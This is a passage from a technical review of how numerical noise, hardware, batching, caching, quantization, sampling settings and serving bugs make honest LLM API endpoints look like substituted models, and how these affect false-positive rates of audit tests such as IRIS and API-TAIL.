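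In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these shifts on four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using three NVIDIA GPUs (the A100, A6000 and H200) and Huawei's Ascend 910. For each combination of model, chip and batch size, they asked ten exam questions 50 times, batched them with other randomly chosen questions, and recorded the ten most likely candidates for each token. They stopped the comparison once any run chose a different token.

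About 90% of the recorded probabilities varied by less than 0.01% between the highest and lowest of the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by 5% or more. The first figure understates the noise because most of the ten candidate tokens had probabilities near 0. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more. The logits varied by similar amounts at every probability level, so the pattern comes from softmax, which turns a given change in logits into a smaller change in probability near 0 and 1.

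Variation was similar in size across all four models and all four chips, and across versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues measured the variation on each chip but not the disagreement between chips.

Yuan and colleagues varied the number of GPUs as well as the batch size, so their results include some hardware differences. The standard deviation of the top token's probability averaged 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in BF16, depending on the model, task and GPU type. In FP16 it was six to nine times smaller, which agrees well with the eightfold difference in step size.

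Fu and colleagues conclude that noise probably has a non-negligible effect on sampled text, but they did not generate any text to test this. An auditor who doesn't know the seed would have trouble seeing the effect, because she would need about 40,000 draws at the same position before a shift in a token's probability from 50% to 50.5% amounted to two standard errors. Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 30 competition math problems. Across six hardware setups, the average accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the model. For one of the four models, average accuracy varied more in FP32 than in BF16, which suggests that sampling randomness hid most of the numerical effect.

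Sampling filters can magnify a small shift in probability. Suppose top-p is set to 0.9, and the probabilities of the two most likely tokens add up to 0.9001 in one run and 0.8999 in another. If the third token has a probability of 5%, the software excludes it in the first run but can sample it in the second.

If the auditor and the provider share a seed, each draw is again a comparison of two fixed scores, and noise can change the result only when those scores are nearly tied.

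### Hardware and batch size

In the broadest test of hardware, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types (the L40S and the A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). Two of the models were *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The table gives the results for MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. A problem counts as divergent if any of the 12 outputs differs from the others.

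| Model | Divergent in BF16 | In FP16 | In FP32 | Average position of first difference (BF16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% | token 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 100% | 87.8% | 6.0% | token 77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.2% | 37.6% | 1.8% | token 104 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.6% | 36.0% | 9.2% | token 38 |

For the first model in FP32, the figure is 2.2% in the paper's main text but 5.8% in its appendix. With either figure, the number format has by far the largest effect in the study. Computing in FP32 removes most of the divergence, but it is considerably slower and uses considerably more memory.

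The effect on accuracy was much smaller. On MATH500 in BF16, the standard deviation of the score across the 12 configurations was between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points. The paper's best-known figure, a 9% variation in accuracy, comes from the first model on AIME'24, a competition with only 30 problems. This figure is also a standard deviation, not the difference between the best and worst configurations. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9% is slightly less than three problems.

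The GPU type and count affected the size of the noise much less than the number format did. The A100 was slightly noisier than the L40S. Four L40S GPUs were usually noisier than two, but four A100s were often less noisy than two.

These figures describe variation within one type of hardware, and variation between types can be larger. Cooper and colleagues ran the same problems in BF16 on an A100, an L40S and an H100, each time on a single GPU. Depending on the model and task, 31% to 100% of the problems produced different text on at least two of the three GPUs. When they repeated the runs on the same GPU with a different seed, at most 25% of the outputs differed. Under greedy decoding, the seed can affect the output only by changing the makeup of the batches. In those repeats, the gap between the top two tokens was identical to the last bit at 95% to 99% of positions.

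Server load can matter more than Cooper and colleagues' results suggest, because they used a batch size of 32 throughout. Their repeats changed which requests ran together much more than how many, whereas on a commercial server the number can change from moment to moment. Chu and colleagues measured flip rates of 0.3% to 1.3% from batching alone, which are high enough to make most answers of a few hundred tokens diverge.

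Studies have produced conflicting results on whether larger batches make the noise worse. Fu and colleagues found that variation increased as batches grew from 2 to 16 requests. Yuan and colleagues reported the opposite for batches of 8 to 32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no effect, with the standard deviation of the noise changing by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64.

These results disagree partly because the studies made different comparisons. Fu and colleagues kept the batch size fixed and changed the other requests. Yuan and colleagues also kept it fixed but changed the GPUs, so they measured how much hardware matters at each batch size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared running a text in a batch with running the same text alone. The trend that Yuan and colleagues call consistent is also weak. On MATH500, their measure for the first model falls only from 0.38 to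 0.34 percentage points between batches of 8 and 32, and on AIME'24 the largest batch is the noisiest for one of the four models.

The noise probably changes in steps with batch size, because software switches between a limited number of kernels. It can stay the same over a wide range of batch sizes and then change abruptly. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got exactly the same noise statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64. With sequences of 384 tokens, about 54% of the gaps changed in a batch of 16, but none did in a batch of 32. With 512 tokens, none changed at any batch size they tried. An auditor who measured her reference deployment at that length would conclude that it had no noise.

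### Caching and quantized weights

The experiments in *Same Request, Different Answer* also show how the effect of prefix caching depends on quantization. The experimenters ran Qwen2.5-7B at four precisions in llama.cpp on 80 tool-use tasks of about ten requests each. They repeated this with the tasks in ten random orders and compared the results with and without the cache:

| Weights | Tasks that changed | Median change in the gap (logits) |
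|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 0.028 |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 0.10 |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 0.16 |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 0.14 |

Quantization could increase divergence by creating more near ties or by making the noise larger. The share of tokens with a gap below 0.1 was 0.5% to 0.6% at all four precisions, but the noise grew about fivefold.

A further test traced most of this growth to the arithmetic. The experimenters converted the 4-bit weights back into a 16-bit file, which kept their rounded values but made llama.cpp use its 16-bit kernels. The share of tasks that changed fell from 81.9% to 33.4% on the same task orders. The kernels for quantized weights also round activations to 8 bits, so a tiny difference can become much larger if it changes which way a value rounds. The experimenters did not test whether this rounding is the cause. Other serving programs use different kernels, so the amplification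 may not occur in them.

The 4-bit runs also give the most direct measurement of how the gap affects the risk of a flip:

| Gap without the cache (logits) | Positions | Flips with the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 (42%) |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 (24%) |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 (8%) |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 (0.6%) |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 |

More than a third of the flips happened at gaps above 0.3, which is about twice the median change. Large shifts are rare, but many more positions have moderate gaps than tiny ones. An auditor who measures only the typical noise would therefore underestimate how far apart two tokens can be and still swap. She would also underestimate the noise of an endpoint that openly serves 4-bit weights if she measured the noise on a 16-bit reference deployment.

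At 16 bits, caching changed only 3.5% of the answers to single grade-school math problems, against 42% to 48% with quantized weights. If each of ten requests in a tool-use task had an independent 3.5% chance of changing, about 30% of the tasks would change, which is not far from the measured 37.4%. This is only a rough check because the two workloads differ in other ways, but it is consistent with longer tasks changing more often mainly because they have more chances for a flip.

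*Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) reports a much higher rate for single problems in BF16. Its experiment continued each of 200 partly finished answers twice, once from the stored keys and values and once after recomputing them from the same text. The two continuations differed in 83% of cases, first diverging after a median of 88 tokens. The final answer changed in 24.5% of cases, and in 10% it switched between right and wrong. BF16's coarser rounding probably explains part of the difference from the 3.5%, and longer answers may explain more.

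In both studies, answers changed from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, and neither study detected a change in overall accuracy. A drop in accuracy would therefore be better evidence of substitution than changes in individual answers, but an auditor needs many questions to detect a small drop.

### Long reasoning outputs

Reasoning models are more likely than ordinary models to produce different text from one run to the next. In FP16 tests by Yuan and colleagues, answers to 86% to 88% of MATH500 problems diverged for the two reasoning models, compared with 36% to 38% for the two ordinary ones. The difference is harder to see in BF16, because nearly every long answer diverges at that precision.

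Yuan and colleagues point out that the two most likely tokens often have very close probabilities in reasoning models, so each token is more likely to change. Chu and colleagues found some support for this, but the difference was modest. Their reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, changed 1.0% to 1.2% of its tokens, compared with 0.7% to 1.3% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and the ordinary model had the higher rate on programming problems. The number of tokens probably matters more, since a chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens and the text can diverge at any of them.

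Output length also becomes unpredictable. On AIME'24 in BF16, the number of tokens that a reasoning model wrote for the same problem had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 across the 12 configurations, compared with 119 to 211 for the ordinary models. The token limits exaggerate this contrast, because they were 32,768 for reasoning models and only 2,048 for the others. Even so, the ordinary models stayed far below the maximum standard deviation possible under their limit, which is about 1,070.

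Once two chains of thought diverge, one may reach an answer quickly while the other continues with a different approach or more checking. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that the choice of the first token has a lasting effect on how long a model reasons. The effect remained when the experimenters changed only that token and kept the reasoning text after it the same. They chose the tokens deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure numerical noise, but it shows how a single changed token could lead to a much longer or shorter answer.

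## Which settings and faults make an honest endpoint look like another model?

Numerical noise usually moves the gap between the two best logits by less than 0.1 in either direction, but a provider's settings can move it by 1 or more, always in the same direction. According to *API-TAIL*, providers usually don't document these settings. They also make mistakes, and an auditor can find that a faulty server's output differs from the expected output as much as a cheaper model's would.

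### Sampling settings

The table applies other settings to the earlier example of three possible tokens, here called A, B and C, with logits of 5, 4 and 1. In the two rows with penalties, A has already appeared in the text.

| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, nothing else | 72% | 27% | 1.3% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.03% |
| Temperature 2 | 57% | 35% | 7.8% |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 73% | 27% | 0 |
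| Repetition penalty of 1.1 | 62% | 36% | 1.8% |
| Presence penalty of 1.5 | 37% | 60% | 3.0% |

Raising the temperature makes lower-ranked tokens appear more often without changing the ranking. If the auditor scores the text at a temperature of 1 but the endpoint runs at 2, token C appears about six times as often as the reference predicts, which might also happen if the endpoint served a different model.

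If the endpoint applies top-p at 0.9 and the reference doesn't, token C never appears. The auditor would need about 225 draws at this position before the absence of C, a 1.3% token, became significant at the 5% level. If instead the reference applies the cutoff and the endpoint doesn't, a single C looks like proof of substitution, because the reference gives it a probability of exactly 0. It's safer to score with all cutoffs switched off.

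A *presence penalty* subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared. A *repetition penalty* divides the logit by a constant if it is positive and multiplies it if it is negative, so the effect depends on the size of the logit. A penalty of 1.1 lowers a logit of 5 by 0.45 and a logit of 20 by 1.8. Both penalties can change the ranking of tokens, as in the last row of the table, so they also affect greedy decoding. They have little effect at the start of an answer and more as the answer uses more distinct tokens. *API-TAIL* reports a presence penalty of about 1.5 on a model developer's own endpoint, so penalties are not limited to obscure resellers.

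Two servers can share all these settings and still sample by different methods. One common method draws a single random number between 0 and 1, then adds up the tokens' probabilities until the total exceeds it. A draw of 0.8 selects B, because A brings the total only to 0.72. vLLM's Gumbel method, described earlier, uses a separate random number for every token. Both methods produce the same distribution, so comparing distributions can't distinguish them. But they use the random numbers differently, so the same seed gives unrelated tokens. In the example, two unrelated draws at temperature 1 agree 59% of the time, so an auditor who repeated the provider's draws with the right seed but the wrong method would see mismatches at 41% of such positions.

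### Changes to the prompt

Before a chat model can answer, software converts the conversation into one text, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The rules for this are the model's *chat template*. Many providers also add a default *system prompt*, instructions that come before the customer's first message.

If the provider's template or system prompt differs from the auditor's, the model receives a different input from the one the auditor scores, which can change every probability even with exact arithmetic and greedy decoding. One endpoint in *API-TAIL* openly adds its own system prompt, and the audit flagged it 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on longer ones.

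Many recent models also have a setting for *reasoning effort*, which controls how much reasoning they generate before they answer. The setting affects even trivial outputs. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had to produce random digits. At minimal effort, 41% of its answers began with 274, compared with 8% at high effort.

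### Ignored parameters and temperature 0

An auditor can't always fix these differences by requesting the settings she wants. Six of the 36 endpoints that *API-TAIL* probed showed no detectable change when the requested temperature went from 0 to 1. Some providers override requests deliberately. Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight Kimi models, states in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that its API enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 whenever the model reasons before answering. A greedy comparison would then fail even on the developer's own API.

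Developers don't always use the same settings for every task either. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives a top-p of 0.95 for single-step tasks and 1.0 for tasks in which the model works as an agent.

Even when an endpoint applies a temperature of 0, different software resolves exact ties between logits in different ways. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found that PyTorch picks the token with the lowest number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy, a serving program, picks arbitrarily because parallel threads race to deliver the result. When Pape and colleagues made LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule, one model's score on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, fell by 3.54 percentage points, or seven questions. Scores in other configurations changed little or not at all.

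### One model in five serving programs

The main experiment in *The Silent Hyperparameter* (May 2026) measures the effect of the inference engine, the program that serves the model, on its own. Pape and colleagues ran five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. They kept the weights in FP16, used one H100, processed one request at a time with greedy decoding, and applied the chat template themselves so that every engine received the same text.

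The largest difference was 16.6 points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Four of the six programs (Transformers, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp) scored between 78.2% and 78.5%, while LMDeploy scored 73.5% and Ollama 61.9%.

Pape and colleagues traced most of the difference to two defaults. Ollama applied a repetition penalty of 1.1. It also added a token that marks the beginning of the text, even in the mode that is supposed to leave the prompt alone, and LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. The template already contains this token, so the model presumably saw it twice. The table shows how many points each correction recovered on GSM8K:

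| Model and engine | Gap to the reference | Removing the extra token | Removing the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B in Ollama | −16.6 | +7.4 | +11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B in Ollama | −9.9 | +8.3 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B in LMDeploy | −4.9 | +4.7 | (no such default reported) |

In the first row, the corrections add up to more than the gap, so the two effects probably overlap. In the other rows, the corrections account for almost all of the gap. Qwen3 4B has no such token in its template, and its GSM8K scores stayed within 0.4 points across all engines.

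Pape and colleagues separate these correctable defaults from *numerical drift*, the differences that remain after an experimenter aligns the prompts and settings. Switching off prefix caching raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.5 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 in llama.cpp. Switching off CUDA graphs, which replay a recorded sequence of GPU operations to save time, changed GPQA scores by up to 1.5 points. Neither optimization consistently raised or lowered scores. The test has only 198 questions, so a 3.5-point difference is weak evidence that a model performs better in one engine than in another.

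The distinction is useful to an auditor because she can copy a default once she knows about it. Until then, the mismatch can be large. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model gave a different final answer in Ollama than in transformers on 27% of the questions. The rule from the opening example, which flags an endpoint at 10 mismatches in 100, would flag this server almost every time. The DeepSeek model's answers to GPQA questions were also more than 9,000 tokens shorter on average in Ollama, which an auditor could easily mistake for a switch to a less thorough model.

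Commercial endpoints probably vary more than this experiment suggests. Pape and colleagues tested only software they could run themselves. Their survey of 200 inference engines also includes 51 managed platforms and 28 routers whose hidden settings they could not control.

### How often an audit flags the right model

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (July 2026) presents IRIS, an audit that needs only text, and measures how honest changes affect its results. IRIS prompts an endpoint for short random strings, such as 16 random bits or eight random digits. Language models are poor random number generators, and each is biased in its own way. A classifier learns these biases from labelled samples and estimates the probability that each answer came from the reference. IRIS flags an endpoint if it gives significantly more atypical answers than an honest endpoint would. It also estimates a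 lower bound on the share of requests that went to another model. Some of the other model's answers look typical of the reference, so this estimate can be well below 100% even if every request went to the other model.

The supplement tests this audit with 80 requests per endpoint:

| What changed | Audits that flagged the endpoint | Estimated minimum share from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 1% |
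| Temperature, to an adjacent value | 8% | 4% |
| Temperature, to a distant value (1.5 or 2) | 30% | 11% |
| Temperature, to 0 (greedy decoding) | 60% | 30% |
| Reasoning effort, between minimal and high | 61% | 14% |
| The model itself | 78% | 53% |

The main text concludes that IRIS does not falsely flag honest changes of temperature, but it cites only the adjacent change, and the rest of the table is less favorable. If an auditor considered a change of reasoning effort and a change of model equally likely beforehand, a flag would raise the probability of a different model only from 50% to 56%. The estimated minimum share separates the two cases better, at 14% for a change of reasoning effort and 53% for a change of model. But the estimate also averaged 14% in the paper's simulations when a fifth of the requests went to another model.

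IRIS does not try to detect changes in temperature or reasoning effort because, the paper argues, a provider earns nothing extra from them when customers pay per token. Customers can also notice these changes without IRIS. Under greedy decoding, one Llama 4 endpoint returned the same 16 bits in all 80 answers, and changes in reasoning effort affect the number of tokens.

This is a good reason for an auditor to look at the answers before she trusts a flag. It is a weaker reason to ignore reasoning effort, because a provider who charges a flat monthly fee saves money when the model generates fewer reasoning tokens. If the API hides the reasoning, the auditor also has to rely on a token count from the provider she is checking.

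IRIS compared providers that offer the same open-weight model through OpenRouter and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. The paper attributes this to quantization and differing kernels, but different templates or cutoffs could explain many of the 14 pairs just as well. In a separate comparison of endpoints with different declared precisions, the paper acknowledges that the provider and the precision always changed together, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of precision either.

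### Three bugs at Anthropic

Serving faults can also affect a developer's own API. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs, and the symptoms differed between platforms.

A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. The error began on August 5 and became worse on August 29, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). InfoQ (2025) reports that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31.

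To an outside auditor, this would have looked like partial substitution, with most answers normal and some from a different source, and it would have been hard to detect. In simulations with 80 requests, IRIS detected substitution in 30% of cases when a tenth of the answers came from another model and in 67% when a fifth did. Answers from the same model on a misconfigured server would probably stand out less than answers from another model. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a customer's requests tended to keep going to the same server. One auditor might therefore have seen almost nothing but affected answers while another saw none, and both would have been too confident in their results if they had used a test that treats requests as independent.

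A misconfiguration on TPU servers for Anthropic's API caused errors while the model generated tokens. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A person who read such an answer would suspect a fault rather than a cheaper model, since cheaper models don't normally do this either. But an automated test that counts improbable tokens would register it as strong evidence of a different model.

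To save time, the TPU software used an approximate version of top-k to find the most likely tokens. Because of a compiler bug, some steps ran in BF16 and others in FP32, so the most likely token could differ between them. The software then sometimes dropped the most likely token, and an earlier form of the problem had appeared at temperature 0. This would have especially misled an auditor of an open model. In the caching experiments described earlier, noise never displaced a top token that led by more than 3 logits. This fault can drop the top token whatever its lead, so numerical noise would seem an impossible explanation.

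Repeating the request would not have settled the matter because, according to Anthropic, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The failures depended on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on. The company eventually switched to exact top-k and moved some additional operations to FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency.

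Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the degradation that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An outside benchmark would probably have missed it too. Anthropic stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Nothing in the incident contradicts this, but an outsider who saw quality fall in late August could not have told whether a bug or a cost-cutting measure was responsible.

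These cases complicate audits of closed models, where the developer's API has to serve as the reference. During the last week of August, an auditor who compared a reseller with Anthropic's API might have flagged the reseller when the fault was in Anthropic's API. She could have reduced this risk by collecting reference samples on several dates.

User complaints are an even less reliable guide to what an endpoint serves. Anthropic investigated another wave of them in April 2026 and traced the problem to three changes in its programming tool Claude Code and related products (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). Those changes did not affect the API.

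### Moonshot AI's vendor verifier

Anyone can serve Moonshot AI's Kimi models, and customers blame the model when a vendor serves it badly. After releasing Kimi K2 Thinking, the company received frequent reports of odd benchmark scores. It traced a significant portion of them to misused sampling parameters, so its own API now enforces the correct values. Moonshot AI also compared third-party APIs with its own and found widespread differences that parameters did not explain.

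Its first tool, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, concentrated on tool calls, the structured requests a model generates to have outside software do something. According to the documentation of EvalScope, an open-source evaluation program that includes a version of the test, the test sends a fixed set of prompts to the vendor and records whether the model calls a tool. It compares the results with those from Moonshot AI's official API using the F1 score, which combines the share of the vendor's calls that the official API also made with the share of the official API's calls that the vendor reproduced. A separate score measures whether the calls have the correct format.

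Even the official endpoints don't agree perfectly. In November 2025 results at a temperature of 1.0, Moonshot AI listed only a lower bound of 73% for the similarity of its own faster "Turbo" endpoint. An auditor who expected 100% would have accused the developer of substituting another model.

A fault in the serving software can cause a much larger difference. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on vLLM's blog, describes an attempt to reproduce the official results for Kimi K2 with its published weights. Moonshot AI's API had made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests with no formatting errors. The first attempt to match this, on an unmodified vLLM 0.11.0, did so badly that the author called it "broken". An outside auditor would have seen a model much worse at using tools than Kimi K2, and could reasonably have suspected that it was a cheaper one.

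The current Kimi Vendor Verifier, which Moonshot AI released with Kimi K2.6, has six parts:

- a preliminary check that the API enforces the required parameters, which a vendor must pass before the rest
- OCRBench, a quick test of image input
- MMMU Pro, which tests how the vendor prepares images for the model
- AIME2025, a math competition whose long answers reveal caching bugs and damage from quantization
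- the earlier tool-call test
- SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks, which the company has not released as part of the package

The full procedure takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot AI also gives vendors early access to models, works with the developers of serving software to fix bugs, and plans a public leaderboard.

The verifier measures whether a vendor's service works as well as the official one, which is what most customers care about. It is limited evidence of the model's identity, because a vendor with the right weights and a wrong template can fail, and a vendor with lightly quantized weights may pass. The preliminary check is still useful to any auditor because it rules out ignored parameters before anyone interprets a score.

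### Is undisclosed quantization a substitution?

The changes described so far leave the weights alone, but quantization alters them. The result is still recognizably the advertised model, and researchers disagree about how to classify an endpoint that serves undisclosed FP8 or 4-bit weights. *API-TAIL* counts FP8 endpoints as ordinary honest ones and puts those with 4-bit floating-point weights in a special category, although its set of legitimate configurations includes 4-bit integer weights. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* treats serving a 4-bit model in place of a 16-bit one as cheating.

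One argument for calling FP8 legitimate variation is that its effect can be small. In tests by Cai and colleagues, FP8 lowered Llama-3-70B's MMLU score by only 0.4 points, while an extra token at the start of the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score by more than 8. It would be odd to call the smaller change fraud and the larger one a configuration error. FP8 is also a normal way to serve a model. Of the 26 ordinary endpoints in *API-TAIL*, 14 list FP8, four list a 16-bit format and eight list no precision. A provider that never mentioned precision has broken no explicit promise, and a customer who needs BF16 can choose an endpoint that lists it.

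There is a case for calling undisclosed quantization substitution, because the provider benefits and the customer can't see the difference. Smaller weights save the provider memory and time, whereas it gains nothing from a wrong template. Precision is also part of what customers are buying, since OpenRouter lets them filter by it. A provider who doesn't disclose it while most competitors openly list FP8 is withholding information that could affect their choice. The operator of Glama, an AI gateway, wrote on Hacker News that he had removed all third-party providers because some were obviously lying about quantization. He gave no evidence, but his reaction shows that at least some buyers regard undisclosed quantization as deception.

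Short benchmarks may also understate the damage. Moonshot AI included AIME2025 in its verifier because long outputs reveal degradation that shorter tests hide. In the IRIS experiments, small Qwen3 models with 4-bit weights produced random bits. The share of their answers that looked atypical of the 16-bit version was 35% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 74% for the one with 1.7 billion and 100% for the one with 4 billion. Two 16-bit runs of the smallest model differed in at most 3% of answers. The 4-bit weights therefore measurably changed the distribution of outputs, though these results don't show that the answers were worse.

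The argument for legitimacy is considerably stronger for FP8 than for 4-bit weights, because FP8 is common and its measured loss in quality is small. When an endpoint lists no precision, the technology alone can't determine whether a quantized deployment is legitimate, so the auditor has to decide before she runs the test. The same 4-bit endpoint may pass if her set of legitimate deployments includes 4-bit weights and fail if it contains only 16-bit ones.

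## What does the variation do to false-positive rates?

When an endpoint serves the advertised model but behaves differently from the reference deployment, a test's false-positive rate can be far above the intended 5%, and collecting more data often raises it further.

### Exact matching

The simplest test flags an endpoint as soon as its text differs from the reference's. As an illustration, let honest noise change one token in 1,000, which is fewer than batching alone changed in Chu and colleagues' tests. The probability that a 500-token answer matches completely is then

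$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$$

so the test flags an honest endpoint 39% of the time after a single answer. Ten such answers all match with a probability of only 0.7%, so after ten answers the test flags more than 99% of honest endpoints. A complete match is still informative, because a different model would almost never reproduce 500 tokens.

Allowing a few mismatches works better than failing an endpoint for any mismatch. With single-pass scoring, the ten answers give 5,000 separate comparisons, and an honest provider would produce about five mismatches. If the auditor flags the endpoint at ten or more, the false-positive rate is 3.2%. A cheaper model that mismatches at one position in 100 would produce about 50 and almost certainly be flagged. The 3.2% assumes that an honest provider's mismatch rate is one in 1,000. If the provider's hardware raises that rate to three in 1,000, the false-positive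 rate rises to 93%.

### Why more data can make the error worse

The hypothesis that the endpoint's outputs follow exactly the same distribution as the reference's is a *point null*. An auditor can test it by giving each token a score, such as its logprob under the reference, and averaging over $n$ tokens. She knows the mean and the standard deviation of the score on her own machine. If an honest endpoint has a mean that is $\delta$ standard deviations higher, and the tokens are independent, the standardized average is centered on $\delta\sqrt{n}$ instead of 0. A one-sided 5% test flags values above 1.645, so

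$$P(\text{flag}) = 1-\Phi(1.645-\delta\sqrt{n})$$

The table uses invented offsets of 0.02 for an honest endpoint and 0.1 for a cheaper model:

| Tokens | Flags the honest endpoint | Flags the cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Averaging reduces the random error but leaves the offset unchanged. With 100,000 tokens, the test flags both endpoints almost every time, so a flag no longer helps the auditor tell them apart.

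Karvonen and colleagues measured real offsets that are larger than the invented one. Their score is 0 when the endpoint returns the token that the reference would have picked with the same seed. Otherwise it is the amount by which the reference's own choice scores higher. They computed averages for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with a reference that ran in vLLM on an H200 GPU:

| Endpoint | Honest? | Average score |
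|---|---|---|
| H200, vLLM | Yes | 0.00 |
| A100, vLLM | Yes | 0.02 |
| H200, Hugging Face software | Yes | 0.06 |
| H200, vLLM, keys and values stored in FP8 | No | 0.02 |
| H200, vLLM, 4-bit weights | No | 0.05 |

The honest A100 has the same average as the endpoint with the FP8 cache, and the honest Hugging Face endpoint has a higher average than the one with 4-bit weights. Over 10,000 tokens, the standard error of the A100's average is about 0.0025, so its offset is eight standard errors. The offsets were smaller for the study's two models with 8 billion parameters, where every honest setup averaged 0.00 to two decimals, compared with 0.04 or 0.05 for 4-bit weights.

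A distance score can have an offset even if the noise in the logits averages zero, because a distance cannot be negative and movements in opposite directions add up instead of canceling. The same is true of a mismatch count. An endpoint that is only noisier than the reference therefore has a higher average score, however many tokens the auditor collects. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *IMMACULATE* that a different model shifts the logits systematically, while lower precision mainly widens their spread. An auditor who sees only a distance can't easily tell a systematic shift from a wider spread.

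### Testing against a set of deployments

The auditor can compare the endpoint with a set of legitimate deployments instead of a single reference. Her null hypothesis, called a *composite null*, is then that the endpoint matches at least one of them. To reject it, she needs a result that would be unusual under every deployment in the set.

For each legitimate deployment $c$, she simulates many honest audits and finds the 95th percentile of the test's result, $q_{0.95}(c)$, which only 5% of those audits exceed. She then uses the largest of these percentiles as the threshold:

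$$\tau = \max_c\, q_{0.95}(c)$$

The false-positive rate is then at most 5% for every deployment in the set. It is much lower for most of them, because the least favorable deployment alone sets the threshold. *API-TAIL* applies this rule to 16 to 19 configurations, depending on the model and the type of request.

The invented example from the beginning, with 100 factual questions, shows the cost. To cover an honest endpoint whose different hardware raises its mismatch rate from 5% to 10%, the auditor has to raise the threshold from 10 mismatches to 16:

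| Flag at | Honest, 5% mismatches | Honest, 10% mismatches | Cheaper model, 15% mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 2.8% | 55% | 94% |
| 16 or more | under 0.01% | 4.0% | 43% |

The test's power falls by more than half, but asking more questions can restore it. With 400 questions and a threshold of 51, the test flags the cheaper model about 91% of the time while keeping the false-positive rate below 5%.

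If the provider diverts only half of its requests and its copy of the advertised model mismatches 5% of the time, the endpoint as a whole mismatches 10% of the time, the same rate as the honest endpoint with other hardware. Counting mismatches can't distinguish these two endpoints, however many questions the auditor asks. The auditor would need another statistic, such as one that measures how unusual individual answers are.

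The largest-percentile rule can leave real tests with no power. When *API-TAIL* applied it to two earlier text-based tests, neither ever detected a provider that diverted 10% of 200 short requests. Leaving legitimate deployments out of the set causes false positives instead. Without the configurations that use penalties, *API-TAIL*'s own test flagged the model developer's endpoint in 27% of audits.

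Another way to test a composite null is to run a separate test against each legitimate deployment and flag the endpoint only if all of them reject. If the endpoint matches one of the deployments, the test against that deployment rejects at most 5% of the time, so the false-positive rate stays at or below 5% without a correction for the number of tests. Gao and colleagues used this rule with 32-bit and 16-bit versions of each model and acknowledged that it may reduce power.

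Which deployments count as legitimate is partly a matter of judgment. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B out of their main honest pool because those runs showed differences as large as those from an FP8 cache, which they considered too big to tolerate. Even with this narrower pool and 10,000 tokens, their standard score did no better than chance at detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the provider and the auditor used the same H200 setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

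For practical use, they suggest a simpler calibration. The auditor makes a small deliberate change to a single reference, such as using an FP8 cache, and tolerates any deviation up to the size that this change produces. She doesn't have to collect a pool of GPUs, but she can't detect smaller deviations.

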